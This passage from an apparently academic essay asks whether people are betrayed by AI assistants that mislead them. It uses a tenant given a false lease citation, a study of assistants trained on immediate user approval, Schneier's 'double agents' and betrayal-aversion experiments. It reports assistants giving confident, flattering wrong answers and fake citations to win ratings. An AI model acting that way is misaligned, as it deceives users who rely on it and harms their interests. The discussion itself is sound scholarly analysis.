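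| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for the question of negligence. Before they knew the result, people liked the two assistants almost equally. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, those first ratings did not correlate significantly with how good the decision was. A developer that compared the assistants by asking users straight away would have had no reason to prefer the one that served them better.

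The participants were real people, but the ratings used in training came from a language model. Results in the shop were also easy to simulate, because a table listed every product's features. For the tenant's question, the simulator would need to know that her lease did not allow early termination. Liang and colleagues argue that the method helps even when the simulator makes mistakes, because the assistant's answers do not influence those mistakes. That is true of random mistakes, but a simulator that misread leases in the same way as the assistant would approve the same wrong answers. More simply, a company could write to users such as the tenant three months later and ask what had happened.

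### Betrayal by an institution

Perhaps nobody at the company behind the tenant's assistant did anything very bad. One manager cut the rating time to save money. An engineer trained the model on ratings that she assumed were careful, and a copywriter who had never heard of the time limit wrote that the assistant was on the tenant's side. *Find the Gap* discusses this as the problem of "many hands". Modern organisations spread decisions so widely that the people involved are rarely able to answer to the people an automated system harms.

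One solution is to hold the organisation itself responsible. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites the philosopher Christian List, who suggests that AI systems might be responsible in the way that group agents such as organisations are. The tenant's case relies only on the claim about organisations. If a company can be responsible as a group, then the company itself made her a promise, allowed three minutes for the work and took her money, even though a different employee did each of these things.

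The psychologists Jennifer Freyd and Carly Smith use the term "institutional betrayal" for wrongs that an institution does to people who depend on it, including failing to prevent abuse or to support people who report it. Much of their research concerns sexual assault at universities. A university can betray a student in this sense by making it very hard to file a report, even if each official she meets is only following procedure.

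Their idea draws attention to what an institution does after the harm, which the three categories leave out. OpenAI responded fairly well, since it withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had misjudged the evidence. The tenant's company would do badly if forty people had already complained about false citations and its support staff had closed every complaint with a link to the help page. The company also couldn't then excuse itself by saying it didn't know about the false citations.

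But the term covers both a university that buries a report to protect its reputation and one that has too few counsellors. Stout could call the first a betrayal, because the university has put something else ahead of the student, while the second has only let her down. Psychologists who want to know what makes a trauma worse have good reason to study both together, but deciding whether the tenant suffered betrayal or carelessness requires separating them. The tenant also depended on her assistant much less than a student depends on the university where she lives and studies, since she could have taken her lease to a housing charity.

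### A service that people mistake for a friend

In *AI and Trust* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes between interpersonal trust, which depends on a person's intentions, and social trust, which depends on laws and other safeguards that make strangers reliable. He doesn't know the pilot of his plane, for example, but he trusts the airline to provide a well-rested one. Because we use the same word for both kinds of trust, we come to think of companies as friends when they are only services, and Schneier thinks we are about to make the same mistake with AI.

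Schneier expects AI to make the confusion worse because it talks like a person and may come to know its users intimately. An assistant may recommend an airline because the airline offers the best deal or because it paid a commission, and the traveller can't tell which. He calls such services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user but secretly work for the company that owns them.

If the tenant's assistant was a double agent, she was betrayed on almost any account of betrayal. The description fits an assistant that takes commissions from landlords. It fits hers less well, because the company behind it gained nothing from the particular answer she got, only from a general habit of giving answers that people liked. If she mistook the assistant for a friend, that would not make the company disloyal either. But a company that gives its assistant a warm voice and a good memory for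 birthdays so that users will think of it as a friend encourages that mistake, and has less excuse for saying later that the assistant was only a service.

Schneier wants the law to place a fiduciary duty on the companies that control such assistants, so that they must act in the user's best interest as a doctor or lawyer must act in a client's. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had already proposed something similar for companies that hold large amounts of personal data. He argues that these "information fiduciaries" should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor owes a patient. Much like a lawyer's clients, users have to rely on these companies and can't see what they do with the information.

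A person can breach such duties without bad intent. A trustee who makes an unauthorised profit from his position, for example, may have to hand it over even if he acted in good faith. Balkin's distinction between care and loyalty also resembles the one between letting someone down and betraying them. A solicitor fails in care if he misreads a lease, and in loyalty if he secretly takes the landlord's money. The company whose model misled the tenant was certainly careless. To show that it was also disloyal, she would need evidence that it kept training on approval because approval was profitable, after it had learned what this did to the answers.

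A legal duty would also add a commitment to loyalty, which her relationship with the assistant lacked and which Stout's account requires. A company that accepted such a duty in order to do business would have made that commitment, whatever its advertisements said.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that the directors of these companies already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If a company makes its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, its directors can't be loyal to those users without giving up much of the business. Calling the company a fiduciary might reassure people without changing what it does. The conflict is milder for an assistant that people pay for, because a subscriber who gets bad advice can leave. But until she finds out the advice was bad, a confident wrong answer keeps her subscribed just as well as a correct one.

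## Do people feel betrayed by such systems, and is the feeling justified?

When the landlord demands the remaining rent, the tenant may well feel betrayed, regardless of what the company knew or what the assistant is. But people can feel betrayed when nobody has betrayed them. A man who wrongly believes that his wife is having an affair feels as betrayed as a man who is right. People can also be betrayed without feeling it, like a woman whose business partner has secretly cheated her for years. Psychologists can find out how people react to a misleading assistant, but their findings will not settle whether the reaction is justified.

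### What people give up to avoid betrayal

Most experiments on the subject study what people do to avoid betrayal, not how they feel after it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, asked whether people treat trusting a stranger like any other bet. A player could take a certain $10 or risk getting either $15 or $8. In one game, a lottery decided which amount the player got. In the trust game, a second player decided whether to give each of them $15 or take $22 and leave the first player with $8. The researchers also ran a lottery that paid a second player who made no decision, to check whether people's choices depended on what someone else would get.

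Each first player stated the lowest chance of winning $15 for which they would give up the certain $10. They took the gamble if the real chance, which they did not know, was at least that high, and got the $10 otherwise, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. A player who cared only about average winnings would have asked for a chance of 2 in 7, or about 29%, because 2/7 × $15 + 5/7 × $8 = $10.

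| What decided the outcome | Did a second player get money? | Average chance demanded | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | No | 37% | 30% |
| Lottery | Yes | 32% | 29% |
| The second player | Yes | 54% | 50% |

The players in the trust game said how likely the second player would have to be to play fair, not how likely they thought she was, so a low opinion of strangers can't easily explain the higher figure. By a rough calculation, someone who values money at face value treats the $8 as worth about $4.10 if they demand 54%, and about $7.60 if they demand 32%. Losing to a person therefore seems to have been about $3.50 worse than losing the same money to a lottery.

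Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this difference a betrayal cost, but they admit that their data do not rule out other explanations. Players may dislike handing control to someone else, judging a stranger's character, or owing their winnings to another person's kindness. They favour betrayal because employers in other experiments who had offered high wages then paid to punish workers who shirked, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found in *Betrayal aversion* that people in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman, generally demanded better odds from a person than from chance. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* cautions that loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, could have contributed to such differences in earlier studies.

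The economists also use the word "betrayal" broadly. The second player was an anonymous stranger who had promised nothing, so on Stout's account that player could only let the first player down, not betray them. All 145 participants in the original experiment were students playing for small sums, and nobody asked them whether they felt betrayed.

### Air bags that kill

The tenant's assistant may be more like a product than a person. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) defend the choices people made in their 2003 experiment. Participants chose between two equally expensive cars with different air bags. In a serious accident, the driver of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. The driver of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag would kill them when it inflated.

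In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 drivers of the first car would die, compared with 101 drivers of the second, only one of them killed by the air bag. More than two-thirds of the participants still chose the first car. People who chose between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, with no mention of a lethal air bag, preferred the smaller one, so the participants had not simply misunderstood the numbers. The results were similar for vaccines and smoke alarms.

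The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks these people misapplied a sensible rule. Avoiding and punishing those who betray trust usually makes sense, because a security guard who robs the shop he guards may do it again, and other guards may copy him. But an air bag can't learn from punishment, and a driver who refuses the safer car only endangers herself. Koehler and Gershoff reply that an air bag has no intentions but can do some of the same damage as a treacherous guard. A family whose daughter survived the crash but died from the air bag may stop trusting car makers and safety agencies, and feel less safe everywhere.

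This reply gives people a reason to avoid such products, but it doesn't show that the air bag betrayed anyone, because a feeling can be useful without being accurate. A man who feels insulted by a ticket machine and shouts at it may get his money back sooner because a member of staff hears him, even though the machine didn't insult him.

Neither the air bag nor Bohnet and Zeckhauser's lottery has intentions, but players accepted the lottery at close to fair odds, whereas drivers would accept almost twice the risk of death to avoid the air bag. One likely reason is that people expect an air bag, unlike a lottery, to protect them, and it kills them by doing what they bought it to do. The tenant's assistant was likewise supposed to tell her what her lease said, and it led her into the debt she was trying to avoid. She could therefore react much as those drivers did without believing that the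 assistant meant her any harm.

How strongly people react seems to depend partly on how vividly they imagine the harm. *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports five studies in which people were more willing to choose the safer product when something dampened their emotions, such as seeing pictures that showed the size of the risks or choosing for someone else. People also minded less if the product would harm them by failing to act. If the same is true of advice, the tenant might be angrier at an assistant that gave her a false citation than at one that left out a penalty clause, even if both cost her the same rent.

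### The more it seems like an agent

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, researchers at the business school INSEAD summarise their theory of how such reactions apply to AI. They propose that when a system seems to have little agency, meaning the capacity to think, plan and act, people's trust depends mostly on what they think of its designer, but when it seems to have a lot, they pay more attention to the system's own motives.

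They also expect people to be more afraid of betrayal by a system that seems more like an agent. A name and a friendly voice might increase trust by making an assistant seem kinder and more capable, but also make a failure more painful to contemplate. The overall effect could be positive or negative, so a company that makes its product more human-like to win people over may put some of them off.

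The INSEAD researchers' model is theoretical, and they report no experiment of their own to support it. Existing experiments support it only partly. Bohnet and Zeckhauser compared a person with a lottery, which differ in much more than apparent agency, and the drivers in Koehler and Gershoff's study avoided an air bag, which hardly seems like an agent. Researchers could test the model by repeating the trust game with an AI system as the second player, giving it a name and a conversational manner for half of the participants and a plain menu for the other half. If the model is right, people should demand better odds before trusting the conversational version when they consider the two versions equally well-meaning.

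There is little direct evidence about whether people feel betrayed by chatbots. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people were clearly displeased with the assistant trained on immediate approval once they knew how their purchases had turned out. The study measured regret, which is directed at one's own choice, but participants were not asked about betrayal. Users of Replika, an app that provides an AI companion, reported great distress when its owner removed some of its features. Their distress was closer to heartbreak, but it came from losing a companion, not from discovering that it had misled them. Neither case shows how many people in the tenant's position would feel betrayed, or by whom.

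### A mistake about machines

The philosopher Joseph Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, explains how people come to trust machines that do not deserve it. If your car breaks down on an empty road and two strangers offer to help, one with a warm smile and the other in a flat voice, you will probably trust the one who smiled. This is usually sensible with people, since someone who cares about you will try harder. But a chatbot can produce compassionate words without feeling compassion. Masotti says the same of guilt. A friend who apologises for gossiping about you and looks miserable is less likely to do it again, but a digital companion can say that it feels horrible and then repeat the offence.

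Some philosophers think a trustworthy party must act for the right reasons, others that it must treat people's reliance on it as a reason to do what they expect, and others that it must share those people's values. Masotti argues that most current AI systems meet none of these conditions, and he doesn't claim that only one account of trust is correct. He assumes that these systems have no emotions, so his argument would need revising for a system that had them.

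Masotti writes about misplaced trust and doesn't directly discuss whether people are right to feel betrayed. Misplaced trust can still be betrayed, as Bernie Madoff's clients found. So even if the tenant should not have trusted the assistant, it doesn't follow that her feeling is a mistake. To show that it is, one has to argue that the assistant is not the kind of thing that could betray her.

Alberto Giubilini makes an argument of this kind on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Following Holton, he connects trust with a readiness to feel betrayed, and adds that feeling betrayed presupposes someone responsible for what they did. He says most of us would assume that only humans have the autonomy and consciousness that responsibility requires. People do talk about trusting their cars, though seldom about trusting the bus, and he thinks that is because they treat their cars a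 little like people.

The tenant's assistant did not offer her sympathy, so Masotti's examples fit her case only loosely. But a clause number can mislead in much the same way as a warm voice. A person who cites clause 14 has usually read it, so we learn to treat a precise reference as a sign of care. The assistant gave a precise reference without taking that care. If the tenant felt that someone had looked through her lease for her and then deceived her, she was imagining a reader who may never have existed.

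On this view, the tenant should stop resenting the assistant but remember to check the next citation. She may find it hard to stop. Masotti cites research in which people gave computers overly polite feedback while denying that computers had feelings. In another study, a scientist spent half an hour showing children that a robot called Cog was only a machine following instructions, and within minutes they were competing for its attention again. So the tenant might still resent the assistant after deciding that her resentment made no sense, and this would not be evidence that the resentment was justified.

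She should be equally wary of forgiving the assistant. If she complains, it will probably apologise, perhaps very well. The apology might make her feel better, but it wouldn't be evidence that the next tenant will get a better answer.

### The right complaint, the wrong target

The tenant's feeling of betrayal may be misdirected but still respond to a real fault, like the anger of a diner who snaps at the waiter because her soup is cold. The company had invited her to rely on the assistant, and she reasonably expected its citations to support its answers. Calling her feeling a mistake about machines would ignore this.

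This view also explains why people's dislike of dangerous air bags is partly reasonable. An air bag cannot be disloyal, but its maker decided how hard it would inflate and how thoroughly to test it. It therefore makes more sense to distrust the maker, as Koehler and Gershoff expect the families of people killed by air bags to do, than to be angry at the bag. If the INSEAD researchers are right, a talkative assistant makes this harder to see because it draws attention away from its designers.

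On this view, the tenant should direct her resentment at the company. She should ask it to cover the rent and to say who checked the citations and for how long. Its answers should also change how she feels, since she would have little to resent if the company had made an honest mistake rather than been knowingly disloyal to her.

Giubilini does not discuss companies, but his assumption that only conscious beings can betray anyone implies that a company can't, and that the tenant would have to find the particular managers who did. Few people accept that about companies. A pensioner whose employer secretly empties the pension fund can feel betrayed by the firm without identifying the guilty director. But if a company can betray people without being conscious, an assistant's lack of consciousness is not enough to show that it can't. Someone who thinks it can't would have to name something else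 that a company has and an assistant lacks, such as the ability to make commitments and answer for them.

### Resenting the assistant itself

It would be fitting for the tenant to feel betrayed by the assistant itself if it had committed itself to her and its answer expressed a disregard for her interests. On the attributionist view, it need not have chosen that disregard. Nobody has shown that the assistant meets these conditions. The strength of her feeling doesn't show that it does, because people also react strongly to air bags, which meet neither condition.

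Whether resentment is justified depends on what the other party did, even if that party can no longer respond. People resent parents who have died, for example, and they are not always wrong to. Similarly, resenting an assistant is not unjustified just because it will not remember a user's complaint once the conversation is over.

If the assistant met these conditions, the tenant could treat it much as she would treat a disloyal adviser. She could tell it what it had done, refuse to rely on it again and ignore its apologies until its conduct changed. She could also resent the company, just as a client whose solicitor has betrayed her can also blame the firm that ignored earlier complaints about him. If the company then replaced the assistant with a new model, she would have no reason to resent the new model for what the old one did, though she might still have good reason to resent the company.
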